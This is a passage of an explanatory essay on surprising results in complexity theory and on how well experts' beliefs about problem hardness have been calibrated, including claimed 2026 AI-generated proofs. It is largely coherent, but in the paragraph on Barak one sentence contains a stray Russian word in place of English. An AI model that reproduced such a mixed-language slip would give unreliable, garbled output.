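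Andrei Toom and Stephen Cook then cut each number into k pieces instead of two. The pieces behave like the coefficients of a polynomial, so 2k − 1 smaller products are enough, and the exponent approaches 1 as k grows. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen used the fast Fourier transform, which evaluates a polynomial at n suitable points in about n log n steps. The last column of the table leaves out constant factors:

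| Year | Method | Steps for n digits | Example for a million digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | Long multiplication | n² | 1 trillion |
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 3.2 billion |
| 1963 | Toom, with three pieces | n^1.465 | 620 million |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n | 86 million |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n | 20 million |

Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that the fastest possible method for multiplying two n-bit integers takes on the order of n log n steps. Donald Knuth conjectured that the bound they had already proved, n log n log log n, was optimal, according to *The complexity of multiple-precision arithmetic* (2010), a reissue of a 1970s paper. Harvey and van der Hoeven (2021) disproved Knuth's conjecture in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. They turn the multiplication into Fourier transforms in many dimensions, with lengths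 that are powers of two, so that additions and shifts can replace most of the slow multiplications. Their proof uses the new method only for numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, though they didn't try hard to lower this threshold.

Communications of the ACM quoted a description of n log n for multiplication as "what people believe is the truth", but nobody had proved it. As late as March 2026, *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* reported that no non-trivial unconditional lower bound for multiplication was known. Afshani and three co-authors had proved in 2019 that Boolean circuits need on the order of n log n gates, but only if the multiple-unicast conjecture was true. That conjecture, which was also the basis for the old bound for sorting on disk, was disproved in 2026.

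*Long rational and Gaussian integer multiplication* (2026) cites an OpenAI preprint of 23 September 2026, "Integer multiplication below n log n", which claims a bound of n(log n)^(1−κ) for a tiny positive κ. Other people have since adjusted the construction to raise κ, and *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) gives a value of about 0.000041. For trillion-bit numbers, this would save about one step in 6,600, ignoring constants. A summary that thezvi reproduces calls the result probably the most shocking of OpenAI's October release, because very few people would have predicted any improvement. Experts have proposed three different running times as optimal for multiplication, and all three were too high if the result is correct.

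### Computing with five states

Some problems also turned out to need less memory than experts expected. To decide whether most of 1,000 bits are 1s, a program would naturally keep a running count, which can take 1,001 values. In 1983 Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul conjectured that a program with a fixed number of states can't solve this problem in polynomially many steps, even if it may reread the bits. David Barrington proved in 1986 that five states are enough for this problem and for everything else that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute.

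Each instruction in Barrington's programs reads one bit and rearranges the five states in one of two ways, depending on the bit's value. Together, the rearrangements leave every state in place if the answer is false and move all five in a single cycle if it is true.

The program for "x and y" joins four smaller programs. The first applies a cycle σ if x is true, the second applies a cycle τ if y is true, the third undoes σ if x is true, and the fourth undoes τ if y is true. If x or y is false, everything cancels. If both are true, the order of the rearrangements matters, and for suitable σ and τ the result is another cycle through all five states. Each layer of gates multiplies the length of the program by at most four, so a circuit with ten layers needs at most about a million instructions. The construction fails with four states, because repeatedly combining rearrangements of four objects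 in this way always ends in no change.

### Proving that no route exists

A nondeterministic program can make guesses, and it answers "yes" if any sequence of guesses succeeds. With enough memory for only a few numbers, such a program can confirm that a network has a route from A to B by guessing the route one step at a time. Most theorists expected that no program with so little memory could confirm in a similar way that there is no route. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi, who was still a student, independently proved that one can:

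1. Suppose the program knows that exactly N points are reachable from A. It goes through every point except B, guesses routes to as many as it can, and counts them. If the count reaches N, B is not reachable.
2. To find N, the program starts with the number of points within zero steps of A, which is one. It then works out the number within one step, two steps and so on.
3. A point is within d + 1 steps if it is within d steps or has a direct connection from a point that is. To test a point, the program goes through all the points within d steps, again guessing a route to each. If their number matches the previous total, it has missed none.

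A wrong guess leaves a count too low, and the program abandons that attempt. For a million points, each number takes only about 20 bits. The same argument works for larger amounts of memory, so nondeterministic space is closed under complement. This means that if a guessing program with at least logarithmic memory can confirm every "yes" answer to a problem, another can confirm every "no" answer with about the same memory.

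### Reusing memory that is already full

Stephen Cook and four co-authors introduced the tree evaluation problem as a possible example of a problem that can be solved in polynomial time but not with small memory. Each leaf of a tree holds a string of b bits, and each inner node has a table that gives its value for every combination of its d children's values. The task is to find the value at the root. The obvious method stores intermediate results at every level, which takes on the order of d·b·h bits for a tree of height h. Cook and his co-authors conjectured that no program could solve the problem with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, even if the program could guess.

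By 2024 Cook's son James and Ian Mertz had reduced the memory to about d·b + h·log(d·b) bits, where d is the number of children per point, b is the number of bits in each value and h is the height. With two children per point, 1,000-bit values and a height of 1,000, that is about 13,000 bits instead of two million, ignoring constants. This is slightly more memory than the conjecture rules out, so the conjecture could still be true, but far fewer theorists now believe it.

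Their method, which builds on ideas that go back to Barrington, uses occupied memory as working space and restores its contents afterwards. Suppose a register t holds a number that the program still needs, and a subroutine can add a value v to t or subtract it again. To add v to another register r, the program:

1. subtracts t from r
2. runs the subroutine, so that t increases by v
3. adds t to r
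4. runs the subroutine backwards, which restores t

Now r has increased by v, whatever t contained. The tables in tree evaluation are more complicated, so Cook and Mertz write them as polynomials. They repeat each computation with different multiples of the old contents, chosen so that the unwanted terms cancel.

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, applied this method to computation in general. He proved that if a multitape Turing machine (a standard formal model that keeps its data on several tapes) runs for t steps, another program can produce the same answer using memory proportional to √(t log t). The previous bound, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constants, the new bound is about 6 million units of memory and the old one about 25 billion.

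The simulation divides the t-step run into blocks of b steps. Each block depends on only a few earlier ones, so finding the last block's result is a tree evaluation problem with height about t/b and values of about b bits. The Cook-Mertz method solves this problem using about b + (t/b)·log b bits of memory. The two terms balance when b is about √(t log t).

Williams writes that for decades theorists commonly believed it was impossible to reduce the memory to t^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0. Some well-known papers assumed this. In an interview with Peterman, in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, he says he spent a long time looking for a mistake in his proof. He asked two colleagues to help, and one refused to read past the abstract.

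The simulation saves memory but takes exponential time, and Williams doesn't know how to extend it to all random-access machines. But combined with a diagonal argument, it proves that some problems that need only on the order of n memory take more than n^(2−ε) steps on a multitape Turing machine, for every ε > 0. Earlier lower bounds for such general machines reached only about n log n.

### Graph isomorphism and parity games

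Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the vertices of one gives the other. From the early 1980s, the best bound for testing this, based on work by Eugene Luks, was about 2^√(n log n) steps for n vertices. In 2015 László Babai announced a quasi-polynomial algorithm, which takes about 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c.

Babai's algorithm for graph isomorphism colours vertices according to their surroundings and tries out labels for a few of them to try to split the graph into smaller parts. Babai proved that the only serious obstacle is a hidden copy of a Johnson graph, a highly symmetric kind of graph, which the algorithm can find and handle separately. In January 2017 Harald Helfgott found an error in the analysis, and Babai repaired it within days. For graphs with n vertices, the new bound on the running time is 2^O((log n)^c), and Helfgott gives c = 3. If the constants are 1 and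 logarithms are base 2, this is lower than the old bound of 2^O(√(n log n)) only above about 5.7 million vertices.

In a parity game, a problem from software verification, two players move a token around a network whose points carry numbers, and the winner depends on whether the largest number that keeps recurring is even or odd. The best general bound for deciding who wins was about n^√n steps until 2017, when Calude and four co-authors reduced it to n^(log m + 6), where n is the number of points and m is how many different numbers appear. Their method keeps a short record of the play instead of the full history, and updates that record rather like a binary counter.

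These results ended long periods without much progress, but many theorists already suspected that both problems had polynomial-time algorithms. OpenAI's November claim about stochastic games, if correct, would provide one for parity games, which reduce to stochastic games.

### Primality, as expected

Deciding whether a number is prime is easier than finding its factors. In 1976 Gary Miller published a polynomial-time test that is correct if a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Randomized tests soon achieved polynomial time without that assumption, with a negligible chance of error. Most theorists therefore expected that an unconditional, deterministic polynomial-time test existed, and in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one.

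The AKS primality test uses the fact that N is prime exactly when it divides all the middle coefficients of (X + 1)^N. For N = 5, these are 5, 10, 10 and 5. For N = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and 4 doesn't divide 6. A 300-digit N would give far too many coefficients to write down, so the test replaces X^r with 1 for some fairly small r, which leaves only r coefficients. It repeats the check with X + 2, X + 3 and so on. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that, after a quick test for numbers that are powers of smaller ones, a polynomial number of these checks is enough.

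Fortnow's *NP is Hard* (2018) lists this result among theorems whose proofs were surprising but which "surprised no one" themselves.

### Problems that have resisted improvement

For many other problems, such as 3SUM, researchers have found only small improvements. In 2014 Allan Grønlund and Seth Pettie refuted the original conjecture that 3SUM takes on the order of n² steps, but their deterministic algorithm saves only a factor of (log n/log log n)^(2/3), or about 2.8 for a million numbers. As Williams explains to Peterman, the approach is to sort the numbers, divide them into small groups, and use a precomputed table to check pairs of groups quickly. Algorithms for edit distance and all-pairs shortest paths have also improved since the 1970s by less than any fixed power of n.

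Decades of failure are some evidence that a problem is hard, but not very strong evidence. The matrix multiplication exponent fell by only about 0.004 between 1990 and early October 2026, then by 0.12 within days.

### Why most surprises are algorithms

A faster algorithm can prove that experts were too pessimistic about a problem, but proving that they were too optimistic requires a lower bound, which researchers can hardly ever prove for general computation. For instance, some theorists suspect that graph isomorphism has a polynomial-time algorithm. If they are wrong, the only visible sign would be that nobody finds one.

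Suppose experts believe that the known algorithms are nearly optimal for 100 problems and that much faster ones exist for another 100. Suppose also that they are wrong about ten problems in each group. The errors in the first group become public when someone finds a faster algorithm, while the ten problems in the second group remain open. The historical record would show ten cases where experts were too pessimistic and none where they were too optimistic, even though both errors were equally common.

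Williams tells Peterman that surprising algorithms appear all the time, while proven lower bounds are usually ones people already expected. He treats this as a reason to doubt his intuitions about hardness. Some unproven claims of optimality have failed, but because of the selection effect, these failures can't show that experts are usually too pessimistic.

Surprising results are also more likely to become famous, which biases arguments that rely on them. *NP is Hard* compares such arguments to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other people have won. It says there had been no surprises on the scale of the early ones since the early 1990s, which is harder to maintain after Williams's simulation and the claims of 2026.

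The October release gives a rough idea of how many attempts lie behind the successes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company tried about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, many not yet independently checked. Most weren't about algorithms, and the failures don't show that the remaining problems are hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom on an earlier AI proof. He thinks that only a small proportion of open problems are much easier than they look, and that nobody knows in advance which ones.

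In restricted models, some problems have turned out harder than experts believed. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication, if correct, refutes the conjecture that the exponent is 2, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц*.

### Which surprises changed practice

| Result | Earlier expectation | Effect on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Karatsuba's method (1960) | n² was optimal | Used for encryption |
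| Strassen's matrix method (1969) | n³ seemed natural | Limited, mostly in exact arithmetic |
| Schönhage-Strassen multiplication (1971) | No firm limit | Used for very long numbers |
| Ellipsoid method (1979) | Unclear | Little direct use |
| Barrington's theorem (1986) | Five states weren't enough | None directly |
| Complement of nondeterministic space (1987) | Impossible | None directly |
| Deterministic primality test (2002) | Expected | Very little |
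| Discrete logarithms in small characteristic (2013) | No improvement in the exponent for decades | Users abandoned some cryptosystems |
| Graph isomorphism (2015) | Uncertain | None |
| Parity games (2017) | Polynomial time seemed plausible | Little |
| Multiplication in n log n steps (2019) | Expected | None |
| Square-root space (2025) | Impossible | None |
| Subexponential 3-SAT (2026, under review) | ETH ruled it out | None |

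How much an algorithm surprised experts is a poor guide to its practical value. Karatsuba's method speeds up multiplication of numbers with only a few hundred or a few thousand digits, which encryption software multiplies constantly. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) calls the Schönhage-Strassen algorithm a workhorse of the GNU multiple-precision library, a widely used package for arithmetic on long numbers.

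For several of the other problems, programmers already had good methods without the same guarantees. Programs from the 1980s can test most graphs for isomorphism almost instantly, and older exponential-time solvers are usually faster than the new ones on practical parity games. Software still uses randomized tests to find primes for RSA keys, because they are much faster than the deterministic test and their chance of error can be made smaller than that of a hardware fault.

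## How confident complexity theorists are, and how often they have been right

Bill Gasarch of the University of Maryland has polled theorists three times on whether P equals NP. The newsletter SIGACT News carried the results, in Hemaspaandra and Gasarch's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 36*, Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* and Gasarch's *Introduction to Complexity Theory Column 100*:

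| Year | Respondents | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other answer or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% | 8% | 9% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% | 12% | 0% |

The rise from 61% to 88% comes almost entirely from respondents becoming more willing to give an answer. Among those who did, the share choosing P ≠ NP was 87%, 91% and 88% in the three successive polls. In Computational Complexity's *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now* (2019), Gasarch gives looser figures for the latest poll, about 80% overall and 99% among people who had thought hard about the problem.

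The respondents were self-selected. For the 2019 poll, Gasarch published an open invitation to theorists "and others" in *P vs NP and Related Questions* and repeated it on his blog in *Soliciting answers for THIRD survey about P vs NP* (2018). His colleague Clyde Kruskal also knocked on doors. The polls record opinions but not confidence, so they count someone who is 55% sure that P ≠ NP the same as someone who is 99.9% sure.

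Unlike most complexity theorists, people who claim to have a proof more often argue that P = NP. Ken Regan (2020), in *our thoughts on pnp*, counted 116 claims on a public list, of which 62 were for P = NP and 49 for P ≠ NP. He suggests that people find it easier to imagine discovering one algorithm than ruling out infinitely many.

### Williams's estimates

In 2018 Ryan Williams published probabilities for a range of open questions in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*. They include:

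| Statement | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|
| Some problem in NEXP needs circuits larger than every polynomial | 97% |
| P ≠ NP | 80% |
| ETH | 70% |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth can do more than constant-depth circuits with majority gates (NC¹ ≠ TC⁰) | 50% |
| SETH | 25% |
| Some problem has exponentially long certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers (NEXP ≠ coNEXP) | 20% |

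Computer Science Stack Exchange (2019) quotes his warning that the numbers are not rigorous and that their relative order matters more. That order is at least consistent with the known implications. SETH implies ETH, which implies P ≠ NP, so SETH can't be more likely than ETH, or ETH more likely than P ≠ NP.

Williams gave P = NP a one in five chance because he thinks researchers understand algorithms too poorly to be sure of what algorithms can't do. This is a good reason to avoid near-certainty, but it only weakly supports any particular number. It could also justify 60% or 95% confidence that P ≠ NP.

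He had doubted SETH for years. In a talk from about 2014, *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he called his disbelief the minority opinion and joked that nobody would prove him wrong in his lifetime. (A proof of SETH would also prove that P ≠ NP.) His attempts to refute SETH failed, but one in 2010 produced the algorithm behind his lower bound for ACC⁰ circuits, and one in 2013 led to a faster algorithm for all-pairs shortest paths.

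### Arguments about belief without proof

Fortnow replied in *NP is Hard* that a 20% chance of P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. He accuses doubters of picking out the surprises, and argues that nobody has found a non-trivial algorithm for general NP problems, such as deciding whether an arbitrary circuit can output "true". In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he adds that P = NP would require an algorithm that finds a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack. The weakest premise is that the haystack is mostly unstructured, because a SAT solver can read the formula, and nobody knows how much an algorithm could learn from it.

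In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* (2012), Boaz Barak, a theorist now at Harvard, applies Occam's razor to open conjectures. He proposes imagining the simplest world consistent with current knowledge in which a conjecture is true, and the simplest in which it is false. If one world is much simpler, or researchers have independently confirmed several of its predictions, he считает it probably the real one. Confirmed predictions are good evidence, but simplicity is a less reliable guide. An exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication would be about as simple as possible, and Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident of it, though he had seen no strong argument for it. OpenAI now claims that the exponent is 9/4.

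Aaronson argues for P ≠ NP by pointing to how much it explains. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, he compares it to the principle that no signal travels faster than light, which also lacks a mathematical proof but which he sees no good reason to doubt. He adds that P provably differs from the class of problems solvable in exponential time. If P = NP, then NP also differs from that class, so he thinks anyone who believes P = NP should explain why NP differs from that class but not from P.

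The weakest premise is that decades of failure to find a fast algorithm are evidence about algorithms rather than about the limits of the people looking for one. A commenter called Anup asked Aaronson whether failure by third-graders would count as evidence too, and compared belief in P ≠ NP to a tenth-century belief that humans would never fly. Aaronson answered that people had always seen birds fly, but nobody has seen anything solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

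Reductions make the failures to find fast algorithms more convincing, because work on thousands of NP-complete problems amounts to thousands of attempts at the same question. Barak points out in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?* that the problems cryptography needs, which must be hard on typical inputs, have no comparable web of reductions. The evidence that these problems are hard is often little more than failed attempts to solve them efficiently.

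Emanuele Viola took the opposite side in his 2018 essay *I Believe P = NP*. As Fortnow summarizes it, Viola argues that past surprises overturned the accepted view and that researchers have found more significant algorithms than lower bounds. The second argument is weaker, because lower bounds would be scarce whether or not the problems were hard.

A proof that P = NP would also imply strong circuit lower bounds. If P = NP, a program could find, in exponential time, a function that needs circuits of nearly the maximum possible size. According to a comment under Fortnow's post, this made Richard Lipton, a long-standing doubter of P ≠ NP, reconsider.

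### What calibration would mean

A forecaster is calibrated if about 80% of the statements they give an 80% probability turn out to be true. A mathematical statement is either true or false, so a probability between 0 and 1 must describe the limits of someone's reasoning. Barak's example is a network with one largest clique. Whether point 17 belongs to the clique is a fixed fact, but checking may take too long. A forecaster with limited time could start with the share of points that are in the clique and raise the estimate if point 17 has unusually many connections.

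You can test such a forecaster on thousands of random networks, but there are far fewer conjectures on which to test a theorist. Suppose a theorist gives 95% to each of 20 independent conjectures, all of which are eventually settled. If the theorist is calibrated, you would expect one to fail. If each conjecture really has only an 80% chance of being true, you would expect four to fail, but there is still a 7% chance that at most one does. So even 20 settled conjectures might not reveal substantial overconfidence, and most theorists will see fewer than 20 settled in their careers.

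The historical record does contain some cases in which experts had a clear expectation before the answer arrived:

| Statement | Expected | Outcome | Experts right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps | True | False (1960) | No |
| A program with a fixed number of states can decide a majority vote in polynomial time | False | True (1986) | No |
| Nondeterministic space is closed under complement | False | True (1987) | No |
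| A deterministic polynomial-time primality test exists | True | True (2002) | Yes |
| Logarithmic memory is enough to test whether two points of an undirected graph are connected | True | True (2004) | Yes |
| Polynomial-size ACC⁰ circuits can't solve every problem in NEXP | True | True (2010) | Yes |
| Integer multiplication takes at most on the order of n log n steps | True | True (2019) | Yes |
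| Memory t^(1−ε) is enough to simulate t steps, for some ε > 0 | False | True (2025) | No |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | True | True (2026, claimed) | Yes |
| VP ≠ VNP (the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits) | True | True (2026, claimed) | Yes |
| ETH | True | False (2026, claimed) | No |
| The matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | True | False (2026, claimed) | No |

Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent programs had checked Anthropic's formal proof of VP ≠ VNP, but that no full review by human experts was on record. Theorists' expectations also differ in strength. The expectation for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came mainly from Aaronson and Ambainis themselves. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) notes that researchers had already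 proved a special case of that conjecture in August.

If the 2026 claims hold, experts were right in six of the twelve cases. Their overall accuracy can't be inferred from this sample, because surprises become famous more easily. In five of the six misses, experts thought a task was harder than it was. In the sixth, matrix multiplication, they expected too fast an algorithm. That imbalance partly reflects how rarely anyone can prove a lower bound.

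Dated forecasts by individuals would be better evidence, but they are rare. In the comments on his poll answers, Aaronson gave 2:1 odds that integers could be multiplied in n log n steps. Computational Complexity's *Complexity Year in Review 2019* (2019) lists that result among the year's theorems. In the same discussion, Aaronson called it plausible that the Fourier transform needs on the order of n log n steps. OpenAI's November preprint claims that about n√(log n) gates are enough.

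### Scoring a belief in ETH

The Brier score measures how good a forecast was. It is (p − x)², where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. For ETH, three forecasters would score as follows:

| Probability given to ETH | Score if ETH is true | Score if ETH is false |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 70% (Williams in 2018) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
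| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If ETH is false, someone who gave it 95% does much worse than someone who said 50%. But being right about just three other conjectures at the same confidence would bring the believer's average score to 0.2275, which is better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Williams is the best-known sceptic, but his score on ETH would also be worse than 0.25. He would do much better on SETH, where his 25% would score 0.0625.

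A single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence, mainly because theorists hold many beliefs and people notice the ones that fail. If you had picked ETH in advance as a test, an overconfident theorist who is right about only 80% of the beliefs they hold with 95% confidence would be four times as likely to miss as a calibrated one. But among 20 independent beliefs held with that confidence, the calibrated theorist has a 64% chance of at least one miss, and the overconfident theorist a 99% chance. Learning only that some belief failed therefore favours overconfidence by a factor of about 1.5.

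Conjectures also depend on one another, so 20 beliefs may amount to far fewer independent tests. If a theorist gave 95% to ETH and 90% to SETH, an algorithm that refuted ETH would also refute SETH, and both forecasts would score terribly. Results can also depend on the same method. Root.cz reports that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, so if everyone had missed one such idea, several expectations could fail together.

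Not every belief about hardness depends on ETH, though. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum (finding numbers in a list that add up to a target), because translating those problems into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

### The unique games conjecture

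Experts were openly divided on the unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, you colour the points of a network with k colours. Each connection has a rule that allows exactly one colour at one end for every colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a colouring that satisfies them is easy to find. You choose a colour for one point, follow the rules to colour everything connected to it, and try another colour if this breaks a rule.

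The difficulty begins when a few rules conflict with the rest, because following a bad one makes the colours chosen after it wrong. Khot conjectured that for all small positive ε and δ there is a k for which it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some colouring satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from networks where no colouring satisfies more than a fraction δ.

The conjecture would settle how well algorithms can approximate a large family of other problems. One is Max-Cut, in which you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between them. A 1994 algorithm by Michel Goemans and David Williamson always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better percentage unless P = NP. Prasad Raghavendra proved in 2008 that the conjecture implies a similar threshold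 for every problem in which you try to satisfy as many constraints of a given type as possible.

In 2012, Barak thought the evidence was slightly against the conjecture, although this tidy picture was an argument for it. He and two co-authors had found a subexponential algorithm for unique games. For a closely related problem with typical settings, it takes about 2^(n^(1/10)) steps, which he considered fairly efficient for networks of up to about 2^60 points. Another algorithm, sum of squares, solved every example researchers had built to defeat earlier methods. Barak guessed that the conjecture was false, but listed findings that would make him more confident in it, such as a proof that closely related problems were NP-hard.

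Khot, Dor Minzer, Muli Safra and others supplied such a proof in 2018. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) describes it as taking theorists halfway to proving the conjecture, and quotes Barak calling it very strong evidence that the conjecture is true. Barak's initial guess was probably wrong, but his method let him identify the right kind of evidence in advance, and he changed his mind when it appeared.

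OpenAI's October release included a claimed proof of the full conjecture. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. She reported that it builds a strange new recursive code and proves the main consequences, including the one for Max-Cut, without relying on the conjecture. The title of a 15 November post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog (2026) treats the conjecture as proved. The conjecture is very probably true, but human review of the proof is still to come.

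### What theorists said after October 2026

Two days after the ETH announcements, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH was "toast", although he hadn't verified the proof. In an AFP interview in The Standard (2026), Paturi said he was surprised and Williams said he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking.

Williams also reportedly said computer scientists should now give more weight to the possibility that P = NP, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said P probably still differs from NP. Both remarks come from a Substack post by Twyman that reproduces a summary written by Claude.

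Williams's 2018 estimates would support such a shift. He gave P ≠ NP a probability of 80% and ETH 70%, which leaves 10% for the case where ETH is false but P ≠ NP, and 20% for P = NP. If ETH is false, only those two cases remain, so the probability of P ≠ NP falls from 80% to one in three. For a theorist who had given P ≠ NP 99% and ETH 90%, it would fall only to 90%. The shift depends heavily on the two starting probabilities, and Williams warned against taking his exact numbers seriously.

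Fortnow wrote on 3 December that he still believes P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader objected that AI might soon do centuries of mathematical research in months, and that few people would confidently predict what humans could not prove in centuries. Aaronson also believes that P ≠ NP, but after the November lower bounds he wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof was not far away. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the VP ≠ VNP proofs may bring researchers closer to settling P versus NP, though they will probably need new approaches.

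## What the cases show about algorithmic progress

These ten problems differ widely in how much progress researchers have made and how much room is left for improvement. The example figures are for a million items, digits or numbers; matrices and linear programs with 10,000 rows; a flow network with a million edges; a sparse graph with a million vertices; and a 2,048-bit number to factor. The figures ignore constant factors, except for sorting and the measured solver gains. The gap is the distance between the best known algorithm and the proven lower bound, so the actual room for improvement may be much smaller.

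| Problem | Best known algorithm | Proven lower bound | Remaining gap | Past gains | In practical use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by comparisons | Merge sort, n log n | n log n | 2.5% | 50,000-fold | Yes |
| Linear programming | Interior-point method with fast matrix multiplication, n^2.25 | n² | 10-fold | Solvers: 3,300-fold (1988–2004), 9-fold (2001–2020) | Solver gains only |
| Mixed-integer programming | Branch and bound, exponential | Linear | Exponential | Solvers: 50-fold (2001–2020) | Yes |
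| 3-SAT | Claimed 2026 algorithms, slightly subexponential | Linear | Nearly exponential | Solvers: from 80 to 191 of 200 test formulas | Solver gains only |
| Factoring | Number field sieve, 10^35 steps | Linear | 5 × 10^31-fold | About 50,000-fold (1994–2020) | Yes |
| Matrix multiplication | OpenAI's method, n^2.25 | n^2.25 for arithmetic circuits (claimed), otherwise n² | None for arithmetic circuits, otherwise 10-fold | 1,000-fold | Only Strassen's method, in places |
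| Maximum flow | Chen and colleagues' method, m^(1+o(1)) | m | An unknown factor | 10^10-fold by 1998 | Not the newest methods |
| Shortest paths, directed | Grishin and Zabokritskiy's method | Linear | 6-fold | 3-fold over Dijkstra's algorithm | No |
| Integer multiplication | Harvey and van der Hoeven's method, n log n | Linear | 20-fold | 50,000-fold | Only methods up to 1971 |
| 3SUM | Slightly below n² | Linear | 360,000-fold | 2.8-fold | No |

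Past gains are a poor guide to the remaining gap. Sorting, integer multiplication and factoring have each improved about 50,000-fold, but their remaining gaps are 2.5%, 20-fold and 5 × 10^31-fold, respectively. A large gap doesn't mean that faster algorithms exist, since the lower bound may just be weak.

### How the gains arrived

Solvers for linear programs, mixed-integer programs and SAT have improved through many modest changes, whose speedups multiply to large factors over the years. Users get each change with the next release. Worst-case bounds, by contrast, tend to stay the same for decades and then fall suddenly. For discrete logarithms in small characteristic, the exponent stayed at 1/3 for almost 30 years until two new algorithms lowered it in 2013.

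For at least six of the ten problems, the algorithm with the best bound isn't the one people use, usually because it is faster than older methods only on inputs far larger than any that occur in practice. The number field sieve is an exception because it becomes faster than the quadratic sieve at around 130 digits, a length people were trying to factor in the mid-1990s. The practical value of a theoretical advance depends heavily on the input size at which the new algorithm becomes faster, which you can't tell from the exponent alone.

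### Sherry and Thompson's survey

Ten well-known problems are a weak basis for general claims. Sherry and Thompson (2021) sampled more systematically in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They compared the courses at 20 leading computer science departments, picked 11 subfields that many of them teach, and chose one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s. This gave 57 textbooks, because some subfields had none in the early decades. They then listed the problems that the textbook authors considered important and kept those that at least one research paper had addressed. This left 113 "algorithm families", each containing the known algorithms for one problem. They traced the history of these families through more than 1,137 papers.

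Sherry and Thompson counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case running time, ignoring constant factors. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. They left out approximate, parallel and quantum algorithms. They also didn't count a faster exponential-time algorithm as an improvement over a slower one, because neither can handle large inputs. These rules would exclude decades of progress in mixed-integer solvers but include a matrix multiplication algorithm that is too impractical to use.

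Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement, even on large inputs. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because their first algorithm took exponential time and a later one took polynomial time. One of these families is matrix chain multiplication, the problem of finding which order of multiplying a series of matrices takes the fewest scalar multiplications. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) gives an example with three matrices, A, B and C, where computing AB first takes 432 multiplications and computing BC first takes 280. Trying every order takes exponential time for n matrices. A 1973 method takes about n³ steps, and one from the early 1980s takes n log n.

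The results for the other families depend strongly on the size of the input:

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

An algorithm with a lower growth rate saves more work on larger inputs, as merge sort does compared with insertion sort. The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for inputs of about a trillion items.

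Almost half of the families barely improved, so the median family is only just among those that improved more. A slightly different sample could therefore have given a much lower median. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft by Sherry and Thompson, found the same three medians with 128 families, which is somewhat reassuring.

Sherry and Thompson also checked whether newer algorithms have larger constant factors. They could count the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, mostly from pseudocode, and the constants had hardly changed on average. They warn that the remaining families may be different, because complicated algorithms such as fast matrix multiplication are harder to analyze this way and may have larger constants. Step counts also leave out the time a computer spends moving data.

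Memory use has improved less often than running time. In *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that in nearly 80% of 118 families, no algorithm since the first has improved the rate at which memory use grows with input size. Many had little room to improve, since the best algorithm needs at most linear working memory in 84% of families.

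### How many problems are already at their limit

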